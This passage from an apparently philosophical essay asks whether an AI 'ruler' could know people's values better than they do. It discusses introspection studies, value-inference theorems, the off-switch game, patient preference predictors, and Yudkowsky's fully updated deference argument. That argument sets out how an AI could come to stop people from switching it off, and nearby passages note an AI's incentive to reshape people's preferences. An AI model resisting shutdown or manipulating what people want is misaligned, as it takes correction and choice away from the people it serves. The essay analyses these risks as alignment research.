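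This result became famous as proof that computers know people better than their friends do, but it doesn't show that computers know people better than people know themselves, because the study treated each person's own questionnaire answers as correct. There is stronger evidence for that claim in the computer's judgements predicting a few outcomes, such as substance use, better than people's own ratings did.

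Much of the work with language models in 2025 and 2026 also tests predictions against what people say about themselves. Park and colleagues' digital twins, for example, were much better at predicting people's survey answers than their choices in games with real money. So recent models have become better at predicting how people describe themselves, but this doesn't show that they have become better at correcting those descriptions.

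People also misjudge what they will do, especially when it depends on their surroundings. Nisbett and Wilson discuss experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other people are present. Participants insisted that the others hadn't affected them. People who only heard the experiments described also said that the presence of others would make no difference to what they or anyone else would do. A ruler with records of many emergencies would predict their behavior better than any of them.

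Knowing someone's traits can also mislead a ruler. It may learn from the resident's friends that she grumbles about everything, and so correctly predict that she will complain of a backache, but then dismiss the complaint when her back really does hurt.

### Theories of how people read their own minds

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people read their own minds with the same faculty they use on others. In his view, this faculty evolved for dealing with other people, and we later turned it on ourselves. We use it to interpret what we see, hear and feel, including our inner speech, in light of our situation. If the resident hears herself think "not those stairs again", she infers that she hates the stairs, much as a neighbour would if she said it aloud. This would explain why people accept swapped photographs so easily. They see themselves holding a photograph they have apparently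 just chosen, and they interpret this as they would someone else's choice.

If Carruthers is right, the resident knows her attitudes better than her neighbours do only because she has more evidence. A ruler that interpreted the evidence much better, or could detect her inner speech, might know her attitudes better than she does. Her backache is different, because Carruthers allows that people can recognise some states from raw sensation without interpreting anything.

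In the study of homes and films, people explained their choices better than observers who had seen exactly the same choices. Morris and colleagues think direct introspection is the most plausible explanation, which would count against this theory. But Carruthers could reply that people heard themselves think "too small" while choosing, and the observers didn't. The experiment shows that people have some private source of information, but doesn't settle whether they have to interpret it.

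Moran objects that someone who has to interpret herself to find out what she believes is alienated from her own belief. The philosopher Quassim Cassam is less worried, because he thinks inference is often a perfectly good way to learn about one's own attitudes. The philosopher Krista Lawlor gives the example of Katherine, who stands by her son's crib and finds herself thinking "have another". She can't tell whether this is a real wish or a daydream. She imagines holding a newborn, notices that it makes her happy, and concludes that she wants another child.

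Katherine's sister might have reached the same conclusion earlier by noticing how Katherine looked at prams. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) draw on Cassam's view to propose a language model that would infer a person's values from her writings, conversations and behaviour. They hope it could notice patterns in our behaviour that we miss, as friends sometimes do. Their proposal is untested, and they want such a model to aid people's reflection, not replace it. This also suggests an answer to Moran, since it is still up to Katherine whether to have a child once she has discovered her wish.

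Schwitzgebel's scepticism extends to current experience. He suspects that people's judgements about the world largely drive their judgements about their experience, and that the judgements about the world are more secure. That could be why the woman looking at a red playing card thought the edge of her vision was red too. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, who is more optimistic, wrote a book examining one person's reports of her experience at random moments. At the end they still disagreed about how far to trust such reports.

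One reply is that people expose many of these mistakes by introspecting more carefully, as the woman with the card could have done. Most of the mistakes also concern subtle questions, and it is much harder to believe that someone could be wrong about whether a burn hurts. Cassam thinks that even knowing about a pain sometimes takes effort, but this is most plausible for faint or unfamiliar pains. Even if Schwitzgebel is right about those too, the ruler doesn't necessarily know better, because its instruments would still depend on people's reports.

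### "It hurts because of the damp"

How far a ruler could correct the resident depends on what she is talking about:

| Subject | Who is likely to know better |
|---|---|
| Causes of her choices | Often the ruler, though she may do well if she consciously weighed a few features |
| Her traits | Friends or the ruler for abilities such as intelligence, but probably she herself for anxiety |
| Her future behaviour | The ruler, if it has good records of what people do in similar situations |
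| Her present attitudes | Usually she does, though she may be wrong about how long she has held them |
| Her present sensations | She does, except perhaps when they are faint or she hasn't paid attention |

A ruler that ignored these differences could make serious mistakes. Suppose she is right 95% of the time about whether her back hurts but only 30% of the time about why. If the ruler averaged the two, it would treat her as right 62.5% of the time about both. Suppose also that, before she speaks, the ruler thinks there is a 30% chance that her back hurts. When she says it does, the ruler should raise its estimate to 89%. Using the average, it would raise its estimate to only 42% and conclude that she probably isn't in pain.

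Suppose a woman says that her back hurts, that it hurts because of the damp, and that she will never get used to it. The rooms on higher ground were supposed to be dry, but the plaster is new and still wet.

None of this evidence gives the ruler a good reason to doubt that her back hurts. The closest case is a 1969 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, in which people agreed to a second series of painful electric shocks. Those given a poor reason for agreeing had weaker bodily reactions than those given a good one, but didn't rate the shocks as significantly less painful. Nisbett and Wilson think that the shocks had come to bother these people less and that they couldn't report the change. But bodily arousal isn't the same as pain, so the ratings may have been right.

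The ruler could rightly give little weight to her claim that the damp makes her back ache. Many people think that damp makes backs ache, so her neighbours would probably blame it too, whether or not it was the cause. The ruler could compare damp days with dry ones and find that her back hurts just as much on both, and that the hard floor is a more likely cause. But the ruler would still need her to say when her back hurts. She may also know something the ruler doesn't, such as that the pain began the day she carried an anvil up the hill. If she is wrong about the damp, the ruler should still take her complaint seriously and fix the floor instead of the plaster.

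When she says she will never get used to it, the ruler may also have good reason to doubt her, since people often underestimate how well they will adapt. But she may mean only that the pain is very bad now, which she is in a good position to know. Or she may mean that she refuses to put up with it, in which case a forecast that she will adapt doesn't show that she is wrong.

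## Inferring values from behaviour, and when it pays to ask

To house people well, the ruler has to know what they value as well as what they will do. Even a ruler who could predict their behaviour perfectly might not know their values, because behaviour depends on both what people value and how they choose, and it is hard to separate the two by watching.

### The man who always says yes

One of the resident's neighbours has accepted every home the ruler has offered him, and the ruler knows he will accept the next one. He may like these homes and be good at choosing what he likes. He may dislike them and be so bad at choosing that he keeps choosing what he dislikes. Or he may have no opinion and sign the form out of habit. He would sign in all three cases, but in the second, the ruler makes his life worse with every offer.

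People do accept things they hate, for example because they fear seeming ungrateful, so that explanation is less far-fetched than it sounds. The ruler could test him by offering a choice between a good home and a bad one. If he takes the good one, he may like good homes and choose well, or he may like bad homes and choose badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is completely general. In their model, a person's policy, π, is what she would do in every possible situation. Her reward function, *R*, gives the value to her of each action in each situation. Her planner, *p*, is the way she gets from her values to her behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes. So

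> *p*(*R*) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer that already knows π perfectly, so it can't learn more by watching. Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, some planner *p* produces π from *R*. They prove this in one line by choosing the planner that produces π whatever *R* is. So a ruler that predicted the neighbour perfectly could attribute any values to him, as long as it paired them with a suitable account of how he chooses.

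The ruler's mistakes could be large. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result showing that, whatever the ruler does, there is some reward function for which the ruler's loss is at least half the greatest loss any course of action could cause. The ruler can't exclude that reward function, because every reward function fits the neighbour's behaviour.

### Simple explanations that are useless

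Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that this doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and describe three explanations that are about as simple as any can be:

| What he values | How he chooses |
|---|---|
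| Nothing | He just does what he does |
| Doing exactly what he does in each situation | He always does what he values most |
| Not doing what he does in each situation | He always does what he values least |

Each of these needs little more than a description of his behaviour, which every explanation has to contain in some form. A realistic explanation probably needs more. If he likes quiet rooms but gives in when a form looks official, a full account has to include how strongly official forms affect him. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A complete account of those people would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann use such cases to support their conjecture that realistic explanations are more complicated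 than the useless ones.

Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. We can reverse the correct explanation twice, so that the person values the opposite and also chooses the opposite of what she values. If the reversed planner is defined by −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, so the reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour. It is also almost as simple, because two minus signs add very little to a program. If the neighbour really loves dry rooms and usually chooses them, it is nearly as simple to suppose that he hates dry rooms and usually chooses what he hates.

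The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest. But they would already have to know which explanation was correct to pick that language.

Nobody believes the reversed explanation of an ordinary person. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. So the theorem shows that knowing what another person values depends on something besides the ability to predict them, not that such knowledge is impossible.

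Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, had described much the same difficulty in the post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano thought even this problem was wide open. An AI can imitate a person by using the most accurate model of her, but to make better decisions than she does, it has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore called the model of her errors "the main affair".

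Simple models of human error work well enough in narrow tasks such as driving. Christiano doubted that they would work for designing a city, a task close to the ruler's. He expected ordinary progress in AI to bring fairly good prediction of human behaviour, and wanted to know what else people would need.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a normative assumption that might be enough to infer values from behaviour, which is that apparently irrational behaviour is a sensible use of limited time and attention. Acting from habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. An AI that assumed this would give more weight to a decision someone had thought about for weeks than to one made in a hurry, and it would have little reason to conclude that someone reliably chooses what they hate.

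This seems a good way to think about most people. Armstrong and Mindermann were less hopeful about a related idea, that biases are behaviour that was sensible in our ancestors' conditions. They thought it would be extremely hard to apply and wrongly assumes people want roughly what evolution favoured. Either way, an AI can't discover from behaviour alone that people are sensible in this sense, because the reversed explanation fits the same behaviour.

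### Taking people's word for it

Asking the neighbour whether he likes his homes produces more behaviour, because talking is behaviour too. A complete description of what he would do already includes his answer to every question. If he says that he loves his new home, the reversed explanation is that he hates it and describes his feelings wrongly.

The same reversal works in the earlier example of 1,000 relocated residents. The ruler assumed that the move would harm 300 people and that reports are right 90% of the time, and so expected 340 complaints, about 79% of them right. Suppose instead that the move harms 700 people and that reports are *wrong* 90% of the time. Then 70 of the 700 harmed residents complain, as do 270 of the 300 unharmed ones, which again makes 340 complaints. But only about 21% of these come from people who were harmed. The ruler should therefore treat a complaint as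 evidence that the resident is unharmed, and worry about the people who say they are fine.

The ruler can't tell which of these is true by counting complaints. Asking people whether their reports are accurate doesn't help either, since the ruler would have to know whether to believe the answer. To infer what people feel or value from what they say, it needs to assume that their sincere statements about themselves are usually true, which is a form of first-person authority.

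First-person authority is then one of the assumptions a ruler uses to interpret its data, so more data can't replace it. Davidson similarly argued that nobody can interpret a speaker without presuming that she mostly knows what she means. A ruler that has learned people's values by relying on this assumption can't then use what it has learned to show that people are generally wrong about their values, because that would undermine its own evidence.

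But a ruler that assumes people usually know whether they like their homes can still conclude that a particular person is wrong. It may find good evidence, for example, that the neighbour is too frightened to admit that he doesn't like his. Economists often infer what people prefer from what they choose, on the assumption that they mostly choose well, and the ruler could do the same without asking anyone. People's choices and statements usually match, which gives some support to both assumptions. If the neighbour says he hates the homes he keeps accepting, the ruler has to decide whether to trust his words or his choices, and it will need some theory of why he accepts the homes.

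Armstrong and Mindermann don't think people's own accounts can simply settle what they value, because those accounts vary, for example with the order of the questions. In a study of a well-known puzzle about risk, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other one. So people's authority about their own values can be no more than a presumption here.

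The same difficulty arises when companies train AI on people's stated preferences. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that this always requires a model of how people arrive at the preferences they state, and that a poor model may lead the AI to learn the wrong values. They studied whether one could instead influence people to state their preferences the way the model assumes. A ruler could do this too, for example by telling residents what it will take a 7 out of 10 to mean. That could make their answers easier to interpret, provided it changed only how they expressed their preferences, not the preferences themselves.

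*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a person's values are rationally connected, so an AI that knows some of them could infer others. If the ruler knows that the resident wants to keep the workshop mainly so that her children can inherit it, it could infer that she probably also cares whether they learn the trade. The paper leaves open what an AI should do when a value depends on a false belief. If someone values smoking only because he thinks it is almost harmless, the AI could know everything about what he wants and still not know whether to help him get cigarettes.

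### Reading the program behind the behaviour

A superintelligent ruler might also be able to see how people's brains produce their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss what this would add, using an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but her opponent, Bob, is playing very confidently. She calls, which means that they will compare cards. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand.

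Her call fits both explanations. But suppose her brain worked like a computer program that we could read. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. If we saw which program she was running, it seems we could tell whether she wanted money or Bob.

This works only if the number called "chance of winning" in the program is her estimate of that chance. A programmer may have chosen accurate names, but nobody has labelled the parts of a brain, so the ruler would have to decide which activity amounts to a belief and which to a desire. That is much the same problem as before, because the ruler would infer different values from different labels.

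We could also watch Alice play other hands, including some where she knew Bob's cards. In practice this would probably settle the matter. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that when we judge other people this way, we already make many normative assumptions.

A few general assumptions might help the ruler choose the labels. For example, people's desires usually change more slowly than their beliefs, so a part of the brain that changes with every new card is unlikely to store what Alice wants. But desires and beliefs may be too mixed up for such a rule to separate, or "desire" may only be a useful way of describing a whole person, without corresponding to any part of her brain.

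The most direct way to find the right labels would be to ask many people what they want and record their brains as they answer. But then the ruler would be relying on first-person authority again, as researchers do when they calibrate a pain detector. Seeing the brain's workings would still help. The neighbour who signs out of habit probably differs inside from one who compares each home with his old one. The ruler could see that difference even if the two men always behaved alike, provided it already had some idea of what comparing homes looks like in a brain.

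### What an answer is worth

If the ruler is still unsure what people value, it may do better by letting them decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple case of a robot whose goal is to do whatever is best for a human, who can't write down exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off.

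In the town, the ruler can move the resident without asking, drop the plan, or propose the move and accept her answer. Let *U* be the value of the move to her, and let the value of dropping the plan be 0. If she always knows whether the move would be good for her, she agrees when *U* is positive and refuses when it is negative. Asking her is then worth

> E[max(*U*, 0)]

where E means the average over all the possibilities, weighted by how likely the ruler thinks they are. If the ruler decides alone, it has to make the same choice whatever *U* turns out to be, so the best it can do is

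> max(E[*U*], 0)

Asking is never worth less than deciding alone, and it is worth more whenever the ruler thinks the move could turn out either good or bad for her, even if the ruler is already fairly confident which it will be.

Suppose the ruler thinks there is a 60% chance that the move is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −20:

| What the ruler does | Calculation | Expected value |
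|---|---|---|
| Moves her without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Drops the plan | | 0 |
| Asks her, if she is always right | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Asks her, if she errs 10% of the time | 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 | 4.6 |

So the resident is worth asking even if she is sometimes wrong. With these numbers, asking her is better than dropping the plan as long as she is wrong no more than about 43% of the time.

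Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She agrees with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means she is worse at choosing. If β is 5, she wrongly refuses the good move about 12% of the time but wrongly accepts the bad one only about 2% of the time. Asking her is then worth about 5.1.

The result changes if the ruler becomes certain that the move is worth +10. Moving her without asking is worth 10, but asking someone who errs 10% of the time is worth only 9, because one time in ten she refuses something that would have been good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of the human's values will wait for her decision only if she never errs. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do, and giving the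 toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

The ruler doesn't have to be certain for this to happen. Let *P* be its probability that the move is worth +10 rather than −20. Asking the resident, who errs 10% of the time, is worth 11*P* − 2, and moving her without asking is worth 30*P* − 20. Asking is the best option when *P* is between about 18% and 95%. Below that range the ruler should drop the plan, and above it, move her without asking.

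Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a more general formula for cases in which the ruler's estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ². If *q*(*U*) is the chance that she agrees to a move worth *U*, then asking is better than deciding alone by

> σ² E[*q*′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

The first part grows with the ruler's uncertainty and with how much the governed person's answer depends on whether the move is good for her. The second part is a loss that grows with the ruler's confidence that the move is good, or that it is bad, and with Pr(*C*), the chance that she overrules what the ruler would have done. If she would almost certainly refuse any move, good or bad, her refusal doesn't depend much on *U*, so there is little to gain by asking.

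A ruler that could predict her answer would get the same 4.6 by acting on the prediction, so the game gives a reason to rely on her judgement but not a reason to ask her every time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI is less useful when it is more uncertain about what people want than its evidence justifies, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. This counts against making an AI extremely uncertain so that it always asks. They assume that the human's decision is the AI's only source of information about her values. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the AI's uncertainty has to match its evidence, and that the AI has to see the human's decisions as a reasonably good guide to what she wants.

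### When each side knows something

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. A superintelligent ruler would know a great deal that the resident doesn't, such as how high the river will rise. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied a version of the game in which each side has information the other lacks. They found that the AI sometimes does best by acting without asking, even when it wants exactly what the human wants and the human is perfectly rational.

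One of their examples is about deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the AI doesn't. The AI knows whether the program that will delete the files is an old or a modern one, but the human doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has the following values:

| | Old program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
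| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best by agreeing only when she has version 2.0, which gives an average value of 1. If the AI instead runs old programs without asking and asks only about modern ones, the average rises to 1.75. This approach sometimes leads to a small loss, but it gains 3 whenever the AI runs an old program that she would have refused.

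Giving people more information can mean that the AI should ask them less often. In a variant with three operating systems, the AI should ask every time if the human knows only the first digit of her version number. If she knows the full number, she can make better use of a question about one type of program. The AI should then run the other type without asking, and the average value rises from 1 to about 1.33.

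Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows how asking can fail because the person doesn't know why the AI is asking. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which its supervisor can't see from the floor. Taking the item would be worth −840 to her if the bracket is failing and +430 if the shelf is sound. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she expects taking the item to be worth +49 and would tell the robot to carry on if it asked. Asking also reduces the payoff by 100, so the robot doesn't ask. But if both understood that the robot asks only when it has seen a danger, she would stop it and asking would be worthwhile.

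The ruler could make the same mistake by asking the resident to approve the new rooms without telling her that the plaster is still wet. Her approval would show only that she likes the rooms she imagines. If she knew about the plaster, her answer would be much better evidence of whether the rooms suit her.

Garber and colleagues also describe the extreme cases. If the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, the AI can always leave the decision to her without loss. If the AI knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to defer to her. The same is true if she can tell it everything she has observed, because it can then combine her information with its own.

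This supports a ruler that knows people better than they know themselves only if the ruler also knows their values, because the human's private information in the off-switch game is what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that predicting a resident's behaviour perfectly isn't enough to learn her values. If she told the ruler her values, it may not need her permission, but it still relied on her testimony to learn them.

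### An AI that has finished learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has argued that uncertainty about human values gives an AI only a temporary reason to defer. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference, and the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The AI is unsure what people value, and treats what they say and do as evidence.
2. So it can learn about their values by watching and questioning them.
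3. Once it has learned everything it can in this way, their objections no longer change its estimate.
4. It then expects to do better by acting on its own estimate than by deferring to them.
5. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to stop people from switching it off, so that it can later act on what it will have learned.

If the AI believed that people's behaviour reveals nothing about their values, it would have no reason to defer to them. Remaining uncertainty that no evidence could remove wouldn't give it a reason either, because it would do whatever looked best on average across the remaining possibilities.

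*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents MIRI's reply to the research group of Stuart Russell, one of the designers of the off-switch game. It describes an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI isn't sure what that colour is, so it might well ask people, but their answers would never make it reconsider the paperclips.

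In the move example, the ruler stops asking when it is about 95% sure that the move is good for the resident. At 97%, moving her without asking is worth 9.1, while asking is worth about 8.7. By the game's measure, this isn't a problem if the ruler's confidence matches the facts, but the ruler may be confident and wrong.

The neighbour's case shows how that could happen. Suppose the ruler assumes that people who accept a home are usually choosing well. Each time the neighbour signs, the ruler becomes more confident that he is happy. If he signs only because he is afraid to refuse, more data will make the ruler more confident in its mistake. Eventually it will stop asking him. Since it predicts his behaviour correctly, its forecasts will never reveal that it is wrong about his values.

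### Reasons to keep asking

One reply to Yudkowsky is that an AI should never be so sure of its model of people. *The Veto Variable* cites Ryan Carey's finding that even an AI designed to defer may refuse correction if it starts with wrong assumptions about people's values or rationality. The AI's forecasts can't expose such a mistake, so people have good reason to want it to keep listening to their objections and to treat many unexpected objections as evidence against its model.

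But this reply works better for the people than for the ruler. A ruler that takes the possibility of error seriously will be less confident, so asking may become worthwhile again. The ruler that most needs correction is confident and wrong, so it sees no reason to ask. The people who build an AI may therefore want it to defer more often than its own estimates justify, but they can't expect it to arrive at this policy just by trying to do what it thinks people want.

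Another reply is that *U* may not exist yet. The off-switch game assumes that the move already has a fixed value to the resident, which the ruler only has to discover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, and may have no preference between some options. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may fully understand both options and still be unable to say which is better. The resident may be similarly undecided between dry floors and the river.

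Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant wouldn't pretend to know which option was better in such a case. It would help the person make an informed choice and respect her decision. They also point out that people's values change as they learn and reflect, and sometimes by choice. An assistant should allow for such changes without manipulating people.

The ruler might still predict what preference the resident will form. But if her preference depends on whether she first sees the film of the flood or her customers' letters, the ruler can't work out which preference to count as hers just by predicting better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how to tell legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones.

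An AI that tries to satisfy people's preferences may also have an incentive to change them. Armstrong and Mindermann give the mild example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. They also show that the incentive can exist even if the AI thinks the new preferences are probably not what the person really values. Suppose that satisfying the resident's present values is worth 10. The ruler could instead make her crave something very easy to provide, which would be worth 1,000 if this craving counted as her real values but only 6 by her present ones. If the ruler thinks there is even a 1% chance that the craving counts, the expected value of changing her is about 16, so a ruler that reasoned this way would need some other reason to leave her values alone.

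Some researchers want AI to defer for reasons that don't depend on its uncertainty. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes deference as leaving certain decisions to people, possibly even when the AI believes it better understands what is right or what they will later prefer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models both a person's preferences about what the AI should do and the instruction she sends it about whether to shut down. If designers gave such an instruction weight apart from her preferences, the AI could have a reason to obey it even after learning all it could about those preferences. That reason would come from the AI's design or from her right to decide, and the off-switch game doesn't provide it.

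This kind of deference can also be dangerous. *ARCHES* warns that if an AI ran a city's electrical grid and let a single person decide to shut it down, many people might suffer or die. The ruler would risk much less by letting the resident decide about her own workshop than by letting her decide when to open the town's floodgates.

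## Can a predicted objection stand in for one that is made?

Suppose the ruler replaces its public hearings with simulated ones. It models each of the 1,000 relocated residents in detail, lets every simulated resident object for as long as she likes, and considers all the objections before it decides. Nobody has to leave work or queue at the town hall. If the simulations are good, it isn't obvious what a real hearing would add.

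### A hearing with nobody in the room

A real hearing could show that the simulations are wrong. Suppose the ruler has judged whether the move harms each of the 1,000 residents, and is wrong about 5% of them, or 50 people. If it wrongly believes that a woman's back is fine, the woman it simulates has a fine back and doesn't complain. The simulated hearing therefore agrees with the ruler about every resident, including the 50 the ruler misjudged. Wittgenstein compared this sort of checking to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

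Now suppose the ruler asks the real residents. They are right 90% of the time about whether the move harms them, and their mistakes are independent of the ruler's. Of the 50 people the ruler is wrong about, 45 correctly contradict it, and 95 of the other 950 contradict it by mistake. The ruler is wrong in about a third of these 140 disagreements. Among the 860 people who agree with it, it is wrong about only 5.

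The residents are wrong in 100 cases and the ruler in 50, so the ruler shouldn't simply believe them. But it can find nine tenths of its own mistakes by investigating the 140 cases where they disagree, instead of all 1,000. An adviser who is wrong twice as often as the ruler can still be very useful, as long as he is wrong about different things. Asking the residents won't reveal that the plaster is wet if they and the ruler all believe it is dry.

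A more careful ruler might keep two models, one of how people are and one of what they will say, and count the second as evidence against the first when they conflict. An accurately predicted complaint is as good evidence as a spoken one, so a ruler with a perfect model of what people say could find all 140 disagreements without holding a hearing. But the ruler would still need people's real answers to check that model.

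The ruler could reply that it will need this less as it improves. If it were wrong about 1 resident in 1,000, it would have to look into about 100 disagreements to find one mistake. It could also estimate its error rate to within about two percentage points without hearing from everyone, by asking 400 residents and investigating their cases thoroughly.

This is a good reply to the claim that the ruler must consult everybody about everything. But a sample shows how many people the ruler is wrong about, not who most of them are. The 400 cases would include about 20 of the 50 errors, and the ruler would go on misjudging the other 30 people. A sample can also miss a small group. If ten residents have a rare nerve condition that the ruler's model leaves out, a random sample of 100 has about a 35% chance of including none of them.

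A complaints office is better than prediction at finding people the ruler has misjudged, because they have the most reason to complain. It is worse at finding objections from people who are afraid to complain, so a ruler that wanted to find its mistakes would use both methods.

### Patients who cannot answer

Doctors already have to work with predicted objections, because they often treat people who can't speak for themselves. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman with severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

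The usual rule is that a surrogate, normally a relative, should choose as the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 studies of how well surrogates do this. Patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, and their surrogates guessed the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them, or if the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

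Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that ignored everything about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would not want it otherwise. On a set of mostly easier scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

In one American survey, 75% of adults said they wouldn't want to stay alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that predicts this preference for every patient will always be wrong about patients who would want to stay alive. A wife who knows that her husband is one of them can correct the prediction.

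Newer predictors use more data. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on ageing to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The models were right up to 70.6% of the time and did better than the participants' partners. How good this is depends on how evenly participants were split, because always guessing the more common answer may do almost as well.

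Earp and colleagues propose a personalized patient preference predictor, or P4. They would further train a general language model on one person's emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. Relatives and doctors could then ask this digital twin what S would want, how sure she would be, and how much say she would want her family to have. Nobody had built and tested a full version when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues answered their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They count the Swiss model as a promising early step and note that two of the critics helped build it.

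Nobody can check such a prediction with the patient it concerns. Researchers can only test predictors on people who are still able to answer, so the predictors depend on real answers, just as the ruler's simulations do. Those answers also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their treatment preferences unpredictably.

Other critics say that even an accurate prediction may fail to respect a patient's autonomy. Some think the decision should rest on her own reasons and not on what other women of her age want. A P4 would partly meet this objection, because it would draw on what S herself wrote. Others doubt that a machine can appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that we don't demand this of relatives. If S had recently told her husband that she would refuse tube feeding, doctors would respect that even if he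 had never understood why. S might also have hated software reading her old messages, so Earp and colleagues would let people decide in advance whether to have a P4 and what it may read.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, presents a dilemma. If S's messages show what she wanted, her family should see the messages themselves, because they can tell when she wrote them, to whom, and whether she was joking. If the messages don't, the model will fall back on what people in general want, but its answer may still sound like S. Marchegiani would use AI only to find S's relevant statements and present them word for word.

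That seems better whenever S had said something clear. The dilemma is less convincing if she left a hundred faint hints, none persuasive alone, because statistical models are good at combining weak clues. But her family would need to know that the answer rested on hints.

Both sides of this debate discuss patients who can't answer. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that an adult who can decide for herself should do so, and Earp and colleagues propose a P4 only for cases where the patient's wishes aren't available directly. One reason to ask a patient who can answer is that asking her is more accurate than predicting what she would say.

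Another reason concerns what a P4 is supposed to predict. Earp and colleagues say it should aim at treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, which may differ from the choice she would actually make. It shouldn't refuse a drip on behalf of someone who would have said no only because of a morbid fear of needles. That makes sense for an unconscious patient, who won't feel the fear. But if a competent patient is awake and refuses the needle, her doctor can't overrule her by consulting a model of her deeper values. A ruler that replaced the residents with such models would filter out every objection it considered inconsistent with their deeper values.

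Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, argue that a patient's earlier instructions should outrank even a highly accurate prediction. Such instructions are usually better evidence of what she wants. Funer and Hempeler also quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call them "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient who signs these instructions is making a decision as well as giving evidence of her preferences.

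### Consent that nobody gave

Suppose a neighbour takes the resident's handcart while she is out, knowing that she would have lent it to him. She may not mind, but if she does complain, he can't truthfully say that she agreed. Correctly predicting her agreement only makes his behaviour easier to forgive. It doesn't give him the permission that her agreement would have given. Doctors rely on predicted consent when a patient is unconscious, but only because they can't ask for actual consent.

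Refusals work the same way. Suppose the town has a rule that a relocation order lapses if the resident refuses it within thirty days. The ruler is certain that she will refuse, gives her predicted refusal due weight, and moves her on the first day. The ruler has missed no information, but it has denied her the chance to cancel the order by refusing.

This example assumes that the residents have a right to refuse. Someone who thinks a ruler with perfect judgement should have the last word will say the town needs a different rule. The disagreement is then about whether knowing best gives anyone the right to rule.

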